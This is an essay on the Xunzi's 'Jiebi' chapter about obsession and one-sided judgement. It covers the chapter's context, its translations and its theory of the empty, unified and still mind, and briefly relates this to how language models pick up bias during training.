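# Xunzi on Obsession and One-Sided Judgement, and Its Use as an Account of Bias for AI Models

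## The chapter, its author and the quarrel of the schools

The *Xunzi* is a collection of Chinese philosophical essays from the third century BCE, named after Xunzi ("Master Xun"), a Confucian teacher whose personal name was Xun Kuang. Its twenty-first chapter, "Jiebi" (解蔽), is about why intelligent and sincere people misjudge things. Xunzi argues that they grasp part of the truth and mistake it for the whole. He calls this condition *bi* (蔽), obsession, and describes a state of mind that prevents it and a standard for weighing competing considerations. He was thinking chiefly of rulers and their advisers, but his account may also have some use for language models, because many people now ask them about matters on which informed people disagree.

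### Xunzi and the courts he served

Little about Xunzi's life is certain. Paul Goldin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, puts his birth at around 310 BCE and his death some time after 238. The evidence comes from remarks in the *Xunzi* itself and a biography by the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later. Goldin warns that Sima Qian's portraits of famous philosophers contain serious distortions. The sources conflict even on whether Xunzi first travelled to the eastern state of Qi at fifteen or, as Sima Qian says, at fifty. Goldin finds fifteen more plausible and bases his birth date on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi* puts the death at about 220 BCE and says Xunzi may have lived to see the state of Qin unify China in 221. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi*, only one source implies that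 he lived that long, and the claim is implausible.

Xunzi lived near the end of the Warring States period, when several large kingdoms fought one another for survival and then for supremacy. Their rulers wanted advice that worked. According to Sima Qian's account, available in the Chinese Text Project's *Biographies of Mengzi and Xunzi*, Qin hired Lord Shang, who made the state rich and its army strong, and Chu and Wei hired the general Wu Qi and won battles. Mencius, an older Confucian, went from court to court talking about the virtue of the ancient kings, but the king of Qi gave him no post and the king of Liang thought his advice remote from practical affairs.

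Rulers received other thinkers more warmly. When the cosmologist Zou Yan came to Liang, the same king went out to the edge of the city to meet him, and the king of Yan walked ahead of him carrying a broom and asked to sit among his students. In Qi the king gave a group of thinkers, the Jixia scholars, the rank of grand master and built them big houses with high gates on the main avenues, partly to show visitors from other states how many talented men Qi could attract. Sima Qian says the scholars wrote books on order and disorder to win the favour of rulers.

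One of his stories shows the kind of difficulty an adviser faced. Chunyu Kun, the Jixia scholar best known for his quick tongue, had two private audiences with the king of Liang and said nothing at either. When the king complained, Chunyu Kun explained that the king's mind had been on riding the first time and on music the second. The king was astonished and admitted it. Somebody had given him a fine horse just before the first meeting and a singer just before the second, and although he had sent his attendants away, he had kept thinking about the horse and the singer. Near the start of "Jiebi", Xunzi likewise writes that when the mind is elsewhere, the eye misses black and white in front of it and the ear misses a drum at its side.

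After the older Jixia scholars died, Xunzi was the senior teacher in Qi, and he presided over the grand masters three times. Then somebody slandered him and he left for the southern state of Chu, where his patron, Lord Chunshen, made him magistrate of Lanling. He lost that post in 238 BCE, when an assassin killed Lord Chunshen, but he stayed in Lanling and kept writing until he died. The *Xunzi* also has him in audience with the kings of Zhao and Qin, and in one scene he tries to persuade the king of Qin that Confucian scholars are useful to a state. His best-known student, Li Si, became chief minister of Qin, and later writers blamed Xunzi for this.

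The argument with the king of Qin was one Confucians had to keep making. They defended inherited rituals, such as long mourning, elaborate funerals and music, and the educated specialists who knew how to perform them. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that everybody outside their tradition rejected these claims. Their most serious opponents were the Mohists, followers of Mozi, who counted the cost of the ceremonies and called them waste. Xunzi adopted much of the Mohists' way of arguing to answer them.

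"Jiebi" begins from this quarrel. The lords of the day have different policies, Xunzi writes, and the "hundred schools" have different doctrines, so some of them must be right and others wrong. In his account, the rulers of disordered states and the followers of disordered schools all sincerely want to find what is correct, and still miss it. He also denies that each side could be right in its own terms, stating flatly in the same opening paragraph that there are no two Ways in the world. He gives no argument there for this large claim, but it fit the mood of the time. According to *The Lost Texts of Confucius' Grandson*, people in the late Warring States increasingly felt that the period's ideas and institutions were divisive and lacked authority, and that somebody had to bring them together. Xunzi was a strong voice for doing so.

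### Three terms

The *heart-mind* (*xin* 心) is literally the heart. Early Chinese thinkers did not place thought in the brain, and Xunzi gives the heart the work that English divides between heart and mind. It thinks, feels, chooses and directs the rest of the body. Goldin translates him as calling it "the lord of the body", which gives orders and takes none. A person also comes to know the Way through it. A fault in the heart-mind is therefore worse than a fault in the eyes, because nothing above it can correct it.

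The *Way* (*dao* 道) first meant a road, then a way of doing something, and then, among philosophers, the right way to live. Different schools meant different things by it. Xunzi means the human way of good government and proper conduct, which the sage kings of antiquity worked out and Confucians handed down. He compares the sages to people who have forded a river and mark the dangerous spots for those who come after. The sages marked the Way with rituals. Scholars still argue over whether Xunzi thought the sages had discovered the Way or made it.

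*Obsession* (*bi* 蔽) means being so taken up with one aspect of a matter that one fails to see the rest. Stanford University's *XÚNZĬ 荀子*, a teaching page for students of classical Chinese, gives the verb's ordinary meaning as "to cover; to block, to obscure". Xunzi uses it in a fixed pattern, in which one thing covers a person's view and so keeps the person from knowing another. He says of Mozi, one of six thinkers he describes this way, that utility covered his view and he did not know culture. Utility does matter, and Xunzi never denies it. He calls such a partial truth *one corner* (*yi yu* 一隅, or *yi qu* 一曲) of the Way. The Stanford page points out that the second phrase involves a pun, because *qu* means both "corner" and "crooked". The phrase therefore suggests that a person who knows only one corner has bent knowledge.

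No English word covers all of this, and translators disagree over the title. Goldin calls the chapter "Resolving Blindness", the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has "Dispelling Blindness", Eric Hutton's complete translation of 2014 has *Undoing Fixation*, and the New World Encyclopedia has "Dispelling Obsession". "Blindness" keeps the idea of something in front of the eyes but suggests a person who sees nothing, whereas Xunzi's people see one thing rather well. "Fixation" and "obsession" avoid this problem but lose the idea of covering. They also suggest a craving, which is too narrow because Xunzi's causes of *bi* include unemotional ones such as distance and wide learning. *Xunzi on Fixations and Their Political Relevance*, by Franz Mang, treats *bi* as an epistemic vice, a standing fault in how a person goes about knowing things. That description suits the chapter whichever translation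 one prefers. This report uses "obsession" from here on.

### The order of the chapter

"Jiebi" goes through seven topics.

1. **Diagnosis.** People take one corner for the whole. Xunzi names ten things that can cause this, in pairs, beginning with desire and aversion.
2. **Cases.** He goes through kings who lost their dynasties, ministers who lost their lives and thinkers who founded schools, and he sets beside each group some men who escaped the fault. Among the thinkers that man is Confucius.
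3. **The scale.** The sage lays all things out side by side and hangs a balance in their midst. The balance is the Way.
4. **The mind.** The heart-mind can know the Way when it is empty, unified and still, three words to which Xunzi gives special meanings.
5. **Doubtful perception.** A man walking in the dark takes a boulder for a crouching tiger. From a mountain top an ox looks the size of a sheep. Nobody should settle a question in such conditions.
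6. **Where study stops.** There is no end to what a person could learn, so a student needs a place to stop, and Xunzi says where: with the sage kings.
7. **The ruler's openness.** A ruler who keeps things hidden will hear slander and drive away honest speech, and a ruler who is open will get the reverse.

The seventh topic at first seems out of place, and it may have come from another essay. Xunzi's writings do not survive in his own arrangement. Some two centuries after him, the palace librarian Liu Xiang found 322 bundles of bamboo strips bearing his work, discarded 290 as duplicates, and made the book from the remaining 32. The commentator Yang Liang put the chapters in their present order in the ninth century CE. Goldin thinks that most of the essays are authentic but that the chapter divisions are unreliable, and that some chapters are incoherent when read alone. The Internet Encyclopedia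 of Philosophy, by contrast, describes most of the chapters as sustained essays on a single topic. "Jiebi" is probably closer to the second description. Its ending on open rulers is linked to the second topic, where Xunzi says that the fallen kings failed to see the danger themselves and that nobody warned them. Nobody can now tell whether Xunzi or an editor made the connection.

### Which English to trust

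The easiest text to find online is the Chinese Text Project's *Resolving Obsession*, which prints the Chinese beside an English version credited to "AI and Chinese Text Project users". The Chinese is useful, though like every modern edition it is an edited text, and a note marks one place where the editors replaced a character on the authority of Wang Niansun, a Qing dynasty scholar. The English is unreliable. Its worst mistake concerns the character 臧, which means "to store" in this chapter but can also mean "good". The translation uses the second sense, so emptiness becomes a matter of not letting one's "existing goodness" get in the way of what one is about to receive, which makes little sense. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry correctly says that what a person has "already stored up" must not harm what is still to come in, meaning that old knowledge must not get in the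 way of new knowledge.

Other slips in the same version are easier to spot, and some are funny. Xunzi complains of the man who studies until he is old and his children are grown and is still no better than a fool; in the English this man has turned into "Xue, the eldest son of Lao Shen". Where the Chinese has every distant region sending treasures to a good king, the English has them failing to. Two thinkers with different surnames, Shen Dao and Shen Buhai, both appear as "Shenzi", so that one man seems to have two obsessions. And in the opening paragraph the followers of disordered *schools* become people from "disorderly families", which hides the quarrel that Xunzi is writing about. (The Chinese word, *jia* 家, can mean either.)

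English readers can use Hutton's translation, John Knoblock's three volumes of 1988–94, or Burton Watson's shorter selection. Riegel (2016) compared them in *Some Glosses on the Xunzi*, a review of Hutton's book. He concluded that Hutton makes fewer errors than any of his predecessors, but still enough that one should read him "with care and caution". He judged Knoblock's translation the most scholarly, with some inaccuracies but with notes and introductions that remain essential. Riegel discloses that he was Knoblock's student and friend, that Knoblock dedicated the third volume to him, and that he still receives a tiny royalty from it. His verdict on Hutton's accuracy goes against his own interest, which is a reason to believe it. The translations also number the text differently, and Goldin notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Xunzi* that there is no standard system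 of reference. He follows Knoblock's divisions, so his 21.6a falls in the ninth of the Chinese Text Project's seventeen paragraphs.

### Language models and contested questions

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next likely piece of text. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. At that stage it will continue any text in any voice, so they train it further. In the best-known method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers then build a second program that predicts these choices, and adjust the model until this program scores its answers highly. Other models working from written principles now do some of the judging. A model's usual answers therefore depend on the writing it was first trained on and on the preferences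 of whoever judged its answers or wrote the rules for judging them. This matters most for contested questions, where informed people disagree about facts, values or both, such as whether a city should cap rents. Economists dispute how far a cap shrinks the supply of housing, and people who agree on the figures can still differ over how to weigh a sitting tenant's security against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. A judge with settled views about rent will sincerely find some answers more sensible than others, and the training can carry that preference into the model.

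Nobody appears to have published an application of "Jiebi" to language models. Xunzi was writing about people, who have a heart-mind and can discipline it, so applying his chapter to language models is an argument by analogy.

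## How a part of the truth comes to be taken for the whole

Xunzi grants that misguided rulers and schools are sincere, so he explains their errors by what they have already learned. A person studies for years, builds up a stock of doctrine and habit, and becomes so partial to it that he is afraid to hear it criticized. He judges other methods from this partial standpoint and is afraid to hear them praised. Xunzi writes that such a person gets further and further from good order and never stops thinking himself right.

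Perkins (2025) argues in *The Priority of Perspective Over Judgment in Early Chinese Philosophy* that, on this account, people shield their views from contrary evidence because they want to be right. He compares this to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. If he is correct, a stronger wish to be right would not help them much.

Other people seem to make things worse. An obscure line in the same paragraph apparently means that they draw a person further by appealing to whatever he already leans towards. Bad rulers above and bad schools below also condemn anyone who does find the Way, which Xunzi calls pitiable. He may have had himself in mind, since slander had driven him out of Qi.

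### Ten sources of obsession

Xunzi next lists ten things that can cause obsession, in five pairs: desire and aversion, beginning and end, far and near, broad and shallow, ancient and present. He does not explain how each one does so.

Desire is the easiest case to understand. Perkins retells a story from the *Huainanzi*, a compendium of the second century BCE, about a man from Qi who stole gold in the middle of a crowded market and ran. When the people who caught him asked why he had done it there, he said he had seen only the gold, not the people. He had failed to consider the risk of capture at all, rather than weighing it badly. Aversion can narrow a person's view in the same way, as when someone dislikes a rival so much that he cannot notice the rival is right about something.

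The middle pairs take more guesswork to interpret. A ruler who thinks only about how a war begins may never ask how it will end, while one who thinks only of victory may forget to store grain for the first season. Near things look larger than distant ones, so a quarrel at court can distract a ruler from a famine in a far province. Shallow learning obviously leaves things out. Broad learning can too, which is more surprising, and Xunzi may mean that a person who knows a great many things can lose sight of the one that matters.

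The last pair is antiquity and the present. An admirer of antiquity may not notice that conditions have changed, and an enthusiast for the present may not notice that somebody tried his idea long ago and failed. This pair is awkward for Xunzi because he took his own standard from the ancient sage kings and, as the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, rejected the argument that different times need different ways of keeping order. He evidently thought a person could follow the sages without being obsessed with antiquity, but he does not explain here how to tell the two apart.

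Xunzi lists each source of obsession beside its opposite, so going to the other extreme does not cure it. Someone who realises that he has been too fond of old ways and throws himself into new ones has only replaced one obsession with another.

The ten are examples, not a complete list. Xunzi ends the list by saying that wherever things differ, each can hide the others, and that this trouble is common to all ways of using the mind. Chris Fraser, in *Knowledge and Error in Early Chinese Thought*, thinks Xunzi probably means that attending to any one distinction or value makes a person liable to overlook others that are also relevant. He points to another chapter of the *Xunzi*, where attention to a thing's desirable side hides its detestable side, and attention to its benefit hides its harm. Mang likewise reads Xunzi as holding that almost anything can become an object of fixation.

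A claim this broad predicts very little. A worried king could not use it to work out which of his concerns is hiding another. The claim gets its content from the cases that follow, where Xunzi names what took hold of a person and what it kept him from knowing, so a reader can ask whether Xunzi is right about that person.

### A king and a minister

Xunzi's examples of obsessed rulers are the standard villains. Jie, the last king of the Xia dynasty, was a byword for wickedness, but Perkins observes that Xunzi explains his fall by what he failed to notice, not by any wish to do harm. Jie was so taken up with his consort Mo Xi that he did not recognise the worth of Guan Longfeng, a loyal minister. His mind became confused and his conduct disordered. Ministers then dropped their loyalty and served their own interests, the common people resented him and would not work for him, and able men went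 into hiding. Jie lost his kingdom and died on Mount Li. Nobody had warned him, partly because his obsession had driven away the people who would have.

Cheng Tang, who overthrew Jie and founded the next dynasty, learned from Jie's example. Xunzi says that Tang kept command of his own mind and governed it with care, and so could keep the minister Yi Yin in office for a long time. Xunzi was an adviser himself, which may be why he judges kings by whom they listened to.

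The ministers in Xunzi's examples go wrong over power. Tang Yang, in the state of Song, wanted it so badly that he drove out a worthy chief minister. He was executed without ever understanding what was wrong with him. Xunzi contrasts him with three men of Qi, Bao Shu, Ning Qi and Xi Peng, who supported their great colleague Guan Zhong and gained fame, wealth and rank equal to his. The comparison suggests that Tang Yang might have had most of what he wanted by helping the chief minister, if he had been able to see him as anything except an obstacle.

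It is hard to call the minister Tang Yang sincere. Xunzi says that rulers and followers of the schools are sincere, but he does not say this of ministers, and he adds that nobody who was greedy, treacherous and hungry for power has ever escaped ruin. He therefore uses "obsession" for both an honest scholar's narrowness and a schemer's hunger for power, and a reader might reasonably want separate words for them.

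### The six thinkers

The scholars are the clearest examples, because their whole fault lies in their doctrines. Xunzi judges six of them, starting with Mozi, using the same sentence pattern for each. He then goes through them again, stating what the Way would be if it consisted only of the one thing each man saw. The glosses below mostly follow the commentary on Stanford University's teaching page.

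| Thinker | What he saw | What he missed | What the Way shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozi | Utility | Culture, including music and elaborate funerals | Profit |
| Songzi (Song Xing) | Desires and the need to limit them | Getting things, which people must do to meet real needs | Modesty |
| Shen Dao | Law | Worthy people | Numbers |
| Shen Buhai | The force of circumstances | Wisdom | Expedience |
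| Huizi (Hui Shi) | Words | The realities that words refer to | Argument |
| Zhuangzi | Heaven, meaning the patterns of nature | Human society and morals | Going along with things |

Shen Dao, in Xunzi's view, mistook law for the whole of the Way. Xunzi also valued laws, but he thought it takes a person of good character and education to interpret and apply them. In a passage from another chapter, which is the starting point of Chen's *Knowledge and Conduct* (2016), he says that even incomplete models will go a long way with such a person in charge, and that even complete models end in anarchy without one. If law were the whole of the Way, governing would come down to numbers, which the Stanford commentary explains as measurable scales for grading crimes and punishments. A ruler could then govern by looking up the punishment for each crime, which Xunzi thinks is impossible.

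The line about Songzi is the hardest to interpret. In it, his Way shrinks to *qian* 嗛, which the commentary takes to mean modesty, on the reasoning that a man who cares only about restraining desire will end with humility as his only rule. The English translation on the Chinese Text Project has "greed", which is close to the opposite and fits badly with a man who preached restraint.

Xunzi's criticism of Songzi also shows that he did not always treat his rivals as half right. In the chapter after "Jiebi" he attacks the saying that people's natural desires are few, which the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry associates with Songzi. He implies that anyone who uses their senses properly can tell that the saying is wrong. In "Jiebi" he makes the milder charge that Songzi recognized the real trouble desires cause but lost sight of the fact that people have to obtain things to live.

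Xunzi says that the Way is constant yet runs through every change, and that one corner is not enough to hold it up. The Stanford commentary regards this as the heart of the passage, because a Way that must keep adapting cannot consist of one principle applied everywhere. The thinker sees his corner clearly but cannot recognise that it is a corner, so he takes it to be sufficient, stops looking, and polishes it. The verb for polishing (*shi* 飾) can also mean covering up a blemish, and the commentary finds both senses here, since these men cover up the Way by polishing their own doctrines. They confuse themselves and mislead others, blinding the people below them if they hold high positions and the people above them if they hold low ones.

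Skill in argument does not protect anyone from taking a part of the truth for the whole. Perkins notes that the thinkers on Xunzi's list were experienced debaters, and Huizi was famous for it. By Xunzi's time the schools had been arguing for generations and had produced more positions, with no agreement in sight. On Perkins's reading, Xunzi's explanation is that the debaters reasoned well enough from what they had in view but were missing some things, which better rules of debate could not supply. This reading goes a little too far, since Xunzi himself constantly argued against his rivals and must have hoped to change somebody's mind.

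Xunzi exempts Confucius from the charge of obsession. He says that this one school grasped the complete Way (the Chinese could also mean the Way of the Zhou dynasty) and that what it had accumulated did not blind it. He uses the same word for "accumulated" (*ji* 積) at the start of the chapter, for the learning that obsessed people favour and protect. Confucius had presumably accumulated as much as anybody, so the fault must lie in partiality towards one's learning, not in having a lot of it. Xunzi offers no independent evidence that Confucius was free of this partiality. The writings of Mozi and Zhuangzi bear on whether they were guilty of it.

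### Part and whole

Xunzi lists his opponents twice in the surviving book, in "Jiebi" and in the sixth chapter. He charges them with putting too much weight on part of the Way. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that he does not accuse them in either list of misrepresenting the facts or of confusing appearance with reality. Fraser bases an account of early Chinese thinking about error on this observation.

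Fraser starts from the argument from illusion, which is familiar in European philosophy. At twilight a person thinks he sees somebody sitting on a bench, walks closer, and finds a small tree. His senses deceived him that time, so perhaps they deceive him often, or always, and he has no way of telling. Fraser thinks this argument gets its force from the assumption that a person has direct access only to things in his mind, such as ideas or impressions, which are supposed to represent the world outside. If one of these can be wrong, we can imagine all of them being wrong together.

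Fraser reads early Chinese thinkers as treating knowledge instead as a skill, chiefly the skill of telling one kind of thing from another and responding suitably. He illustrates this with a passage from the Mohists. A blind man can state correctly that bright things are white and dark things are black, but he cannot pick out the white objects when white and black ones are put together. The Mohists conclude that he does not know white and black.

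If knowledge is a skill, then an error is a failed performance, which Fraser compares to burning a soufflé. The cook has failed, but that is no reason to think he lost contact with the oven. In the same way, a man who mistakes a stone in the dark for a crouching tiger has noticed something true, because the stone's outline does resemble a tiger's. He goes wrong by responding to the outline and ignoring everything else, including the darkness. He takes part of the situation for the whole, as Xunzi says Mozi did with utility.

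Chen also argues that knowledge in the *Xunzi* consists of cultivated responsiveness rather than accurate representation. The idea that people err by looking one way was common in the third century BCE. Fraser quotes *The Annals of Lü Buwei*, a collection from the same period, on the person who faces east and so does not see the west wall. One weakness of Fraser's reading, which he points out in a note, is that Xunzi never uses the language of corners and wholes when he discusses the stone and the tiger. Fraser extends that language to those cases because it fits them easily.

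On this view, illusions give no reason to distrust the senses in general. Fraser thinks they even suggest the opposite, because a competent person regularly copes with them. Nobody would call something an ability if it usually failed, and people who could not reliably tell things apart would have died out long ago. This argument explains well why no early Chinese philosopher argued from illusion to general doubt. It is weaker as a reply to someone who already doubts the senses, because they can ask how we know that our apparent successes are real.

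However, a person may be good at telling an ox from a sheep, or a noble from a commoner, and still wonder whether the whole system of distinctions he lives by is the best one. According to Fraser, scepticism in early China took this form, above all in the *Zhuangzi*. Perkins agrees that some scepticism follows once judgements depend on what a person attends to, and he thinks its extent depends on how much human beings have in common. Xunzi does not accept this scepticism. Yet if any difference between things can hide another, then any set of values, including that of Confucius, should tend to hide its alternatives. Fraser remarks that Xunzi does not notice this consequence and simply asserts that the Way of Confucius is comprehensive.

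### Doubtful observations

Later in the chapter, Xunzi turns from doctrines to eyesight. He begins with the rule that when an observation is doubtful and the mind is unsettled, external things are not clear, and that a person whose thinking is not clear may not yet decide what is so and what is not.

Some of the examples that follow are about people who misjudge what they see or hear. The man in the dark who comes across the stone also mistakes a row of trees for people behind him. A drunk tries to jump a ditch a hundred paces wide because he thinks it is a gutter, and he ducks as he leaves through the city gate because he thinks it is a small doorway. Someone who presses on his eye sees double, and someone who covers his ears hears a loud noise when there is almost no sound.

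In the other examples ordinary people are not fooled. From a mountain top oxen look like sheep, but nobody who wants a sheep goes down to lead one away. From the foot of the mountain tall trees look like chopsticks, but nobody who needs chopsticks climbs up to break them off. People do not judge their looks by a reflection in moving water. When a blind man looks up and sees no stars, nobody relies on him to decide whether stars exist.

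The argument depends mostly on the second group. People already allow for distance and moving water, without thinking, when they want a sheep or a look at their own faces. The rule is to make such allowances deliberately when deciding what is true. Xunzi calls anybody who decides matters under such conditions one of the fools of the age. He says the fool uses doubt to settle doubt, and that a decision reached that way is bound to be wrong. That is an exaggeration, since a man guessing in the dark is sometimes right by luck. But if Fraser is correct about early Chinese ideas of knowledge, a lucky guess would not have counted as knowledge, because it does not come from a reliable skill.

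Something in Jie and Mozi themselves drew their attention to one side, but in these examples the cause of error is mostly outside the person: darkness covers his sight, distance covers the size of the ox, and height covers the length of the tree. Xunzi uses the same verb, *bi*, for all three, and distance was already on his list of ten. Fraser points out this shift from inner to outer causes and adds that Xunzi still holds the observer responsible, because a competent person notices bad conditions and either allows for them or waits. He can then walk closer or come back in daylight, and if he still cannot tell, he can at least work out what is preventing him.

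Perkins's reading of the same passage emphasizes the mind, whose condition shapes what a person perceives and therefore what he judges. The text supports both readings, since the rule opens with an unsettled mind but nearly all the examples are about light, distance, water and wine.

Both causes are present in the chapter's story of Juan Shuliang, a foolish and easily frightened man who lived south of Xiashou. Walking one night under a bright moon, he looked down and took his own shadow for a crouching ghost, then looked up and took his own hair for a standing demon. He turned and ran, and by the time he reached home he was out of breath, and he died. The moonlight cast the shadow, but most people walk home by moonlight unharmed, so his timidity was also a cause. Perkins describes a vicious circle in which such a person's fear makes him see threats, and seeing them makes him more afraid.

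Xunzi uses the story to explain ghosts in general. He says people always decide they have seen one when they are startled and confused, which is when they are liable to take something for nothing and nothing for something. He then applies the point to medicine. A man who gets rheumatism from the damp beats a drum and cooks a pig to cure it. He wears out the drum and loses the pig, but he still has rheumatism. Xunzi says this man is no different from Juan Shuliang, even if he does not live south of Xiashou.

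The rule about doubt begins "when an observation is doubtful", so it can only guide somebody who notices that he is in doubt. The man on the mountain knows that he is on a mountain. Even a shepherd foolish enough to go down for the oxen will learn his mistake when he reaches them, as Fraser remarks. Juan Shuliang had no doubts about his ghosts, and Mozi had none about utility. A doctrine has no equivalent of walking down the hill, or at least none so quick, and a school can go on refining its part of the truth for generations without meeting anything that looks to its members like a correction. Its members feel no doubt, so advice to withhold judgement until the doubt clears gives them nothing to act on.

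## The empty, unified and still mind

Xunzi's cure for obsession is to keep the heart-mind empty (*xu* 虛), unified (*yi* 壹) and still (*jing* 靜). The cure has to be part of how a person learns and judges every day, because someone who feels no doubt will not stop to check his judgement.

Xunzi says that the heart-mind never stops storing things, always attends to more than one thing, and is always moving. An empty, unified and still mind goes on doing all of this, but does not let one part of its activity spoil another.

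### What must not interfere with what

Whoever knows things remembers them, and Xunzi calls this storing. The mind is empty when what it has stored does not harm what it is about to receive. A doctor who has seen a hundred ordinary fevers can remember them all and still have an empty mind, as long as those memories do not stop her from noticing that the next patient has a rash.

Unity is about attention. Knowing things involves telling them apart, and a person who tells two things apart has to be aware of both at once. Xunzi calls this being double. A unified mind does not let one of the two harm its grasp of the other. A magistrate hearing two neighbours quarrel over a ditch must keep both stories in mind, but his mind is not unified if the first neighbour's eloquence changes how he hears the second. The word "double" is an old correction to a text that had the character for "full". Stalnaker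 (2003), in *Aspects of Xunzi's Engagement with Early Daoism*, follows the commentator Yang Liang in treating "full" as a copyist's mistake. The correction is surely right, since Xunzi's next remarks are about knowing two things at the same time.

Xunzi defines stillness as not letting dreams and fancies disorder one's knowledge. The heart-mind dreams during sleep, wanders when idle, and plans when put to use. Xunzi counts planning among the mind's movements, so a person can be still in his sense in the middle of a busy day. Stalnaker takes him to mean staying calm and alert while thoughts and perceptions come and go, without having to withdraw from them.

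Emptiness applies most directly to the scholar who is so attached to his learning that he is afraid to hear it criticized, because what he has stored is harming what he might receive. Unlike the advice about doubtful observations, it can help him even if he has no doubts about his doctrine. He can notice that he does not want to hear the other side and treat that reluctance as a warning. Xunzi does not spell this out, and people are good at hiding such reluctance from themselves.

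Xunzi recommends the three qualities to people who are still looking for the Way. The Chinese text of the next sentence is garbled, but in Stalnaker's translation, emptiness lets a person enter the Way, unity lets him exhaust it, and stillness lets him discern its details. Stalnaker suspects that a student develops the qualities in this order, first becoming open enough to learn something strange, then committing himself to it, and only later becoming calm. He finds another hint in Xunzi's use of the particle *er* before "still", since *er* can mark a sequence. This is weak evidence, because *er* often means only "and". The sentence about entering, exhausting and discerning supports him better.

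Xunzi calls the empty, unified and still mind a great clear brightness. He says that a person who reaches this state can sit in a room and see the four seas, or live in the present and judge the distant past, and he asks how such a person could be obsessed. The description can't be taken literally, and he probably has in mind a ruler who understands how things fit together and can therefore judge cases he has not seen.

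### A ruler nobody can force

Xunzi says the heart-mind commands the body. Other people can force a man's mouth to speak or be silent and his body to bend or stretch, but they cannot force his heart-mind to change its judgement. It accepts what it thinks right and refuses what it thinks wrong, and it forbids, orders and stops itself.

Xunzi's claim that the heart-mind cannot be forced to change its thoughts is too strong as psychology, since long imprisonment and steady propaganda do seem to change what some people think. It works better as a claim about responsibility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldin uses it to argue that a person who goes wrong cannot blame his desires, because his heart-mind could have overruled them.

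The claim also has to fit with the chapter's stories. King Jie's favourites confused his mind without forcing anything on him, so a heart-mind that nobody can coerce may still be open to flattery, habit and fear. Stalnaker points to another chapter, where Xunzi argues that an uncultivated heart-mind is no better than the mouth and the stomach and goes straight for whatever satisfies it. It still rules the body, but badly. Its independence also lets a dogmatist hold to his opinion against argument, just as it lets an honest minister hold to his under threat. Xunzi therefore needs the three qualities in addition to the independence.

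Xunzi illustrates the distracted mind with a poem from the *Odes*, the collection of old songs that Confucians treated as a classic. A woman is picking a wild plant called *juan'er*, but she cannot fill her shallow basket because she is longing for a man who is away, and she puts the basket down on the road. Xunzi comments that the basket is easy to fill and the plant is easy to find, but not for someone whose mind is half on the road. He adds that a mind that branches has no knowledge, one that tilts is not precise, and one that is divided falls into doubt.

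Xunzi uses the poem to warn against distraction, but it could equally illustrate obsession. The woman is thinking so hard about one thing that she misses the plants in front of her. She resembles the king who sent his attendants away and went on thinking about his new horse. Whether we call such a person distracted or obsessed seems to depend on which object we think deserved the attention. This helps Xunzi, since unity then protects against both faults. It also means that praise of concentration is incomplete unless it specifies what to concentrate on.

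### The basin of water

In the best-known image in these paragraphs, Xunzi compares the heart-mind to a basin of muddy water. The Mind is a Metaphor, an online collection of such comparisons, includes a readable English version. If the basin is set upright and left undisturbed, the mud sinks, and the water on top becomes clear enough to show your beard and eyebrows and the lines on your face. A light breeze stirs up the mud, and the water no longer shows even your general outline correctly. Similarly, if a person guides the heart-mind with good patterns and keeps it clear, and nothing tilts it, it can settle right and wrong and resolve doubts. When small things pull at it, it cannot decide even crude questions.

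In Xunzi's image of the mind as a basin of water, the mud sinks and the water clears, but the mud stays in the basin. This suits a mind that keeps everything it has learned. It suits stillness less well, because Xunzi has just said that the mind is always moving, and a basin reflects only if nobody moves it. He was probably thinking of disturbances from outside the mind, not of its own activity. Readers have also long noticed that the chapter describes the mind both as a passive basin and as a ruler who gives orders.

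Yearley (1980) uses this contrast to interpret Xunzi in *Hsün Tzu on the Mind* (Hsün Tzu is an older spelling of Xunzi). He finds two views of the mind in Xunzi, as a director of action and as a spectator of it. The first view is Xunzi's answer to Mencius, who thought the mind only has to extend a person's natural tendencies. The second comes from the *Zhuangzi* and its ideal of detachment, but Xunzi denies that a detached person must withdraw from ordinary life. Yearley thinks that the two views are compatible once one examines how the mind relates to desires and moral judgements. He also concludes that, for Xunzi, moral judgements have only a conventional basis, not a universal one.

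That conclusion goes too far. According to Stalnaker, the philosopher David Nivison contested it, arguing that Xunzi was the moral universalist he generally seems to be and that he valued a clear and calm mind as an ordinary good, not as the supreme religious goal. Yearley acknowledges passages that appear to undercut his reading and explains them as rhetoric, remnants of tradition or youthful ideas, or later insertions. An interpreter may have to explain away a passage or two, but "Jiebi" opens with the statement that the world does not have two Ways, which is difficult to dismiss as a stray remark.

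### Storing without limit or staying open

Scholars also disagree about what kind of thing the three qualities are. Goldin treats them as faculties that everybody has from birth but uses to different degrees. Emptiness, on his reading, is the ability to store a seemingly unlimited amount of information without erasing any to make room for more. Unity is the ability to combine varied information into meaningful patterns. Stillness, which he translates as "tranquility", is the ability to tell fantasy from rational thought. Juan Shuliang, who ran from his own shadow, evidently lacked this ability.

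Fraser translates the first quality as "openness" and takes it to mean that a person stays open to new learning even though his heart is always storing things in memory. He reads unity almost the opposite way from Goldin. In his view, when we tell two things apart we understand each in relation to the other, and being focused means we can also understand each on its own, without interference from the comparison. He takes calm to be freedom from distraction by irrelevant thoughts.

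Xunzi's definition of emptiness supports Fraser's reading, because it concerns harm, and a memory with plenty of room can still do harm. Mozi presumably had room for new facts. On Xunzi's account, his attachment to utility spoiled his grasp of the facts about music and funerals when he met them. Goldin's reading does explain why Xunzi thinks a person can be empty without forgetting anything, which Fraser's reading leaves in the background.

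The evidence on unity is more mixed. "Not letting that one harm this one" sounds like keeping things apart, but a little later Xunzi praises the person who handles all things together. Stalnaker accepts both senses. He thinks unity means harmonizing one's perceptions and ideas so that none obscures the others, and that it also implies an ability to focus on one thing. He disagrees with Goldin's earlier book, which, as he describes it, connected unity with a unified consciousness and an enduring personal identity. The definition does not require a theory of personal identity.

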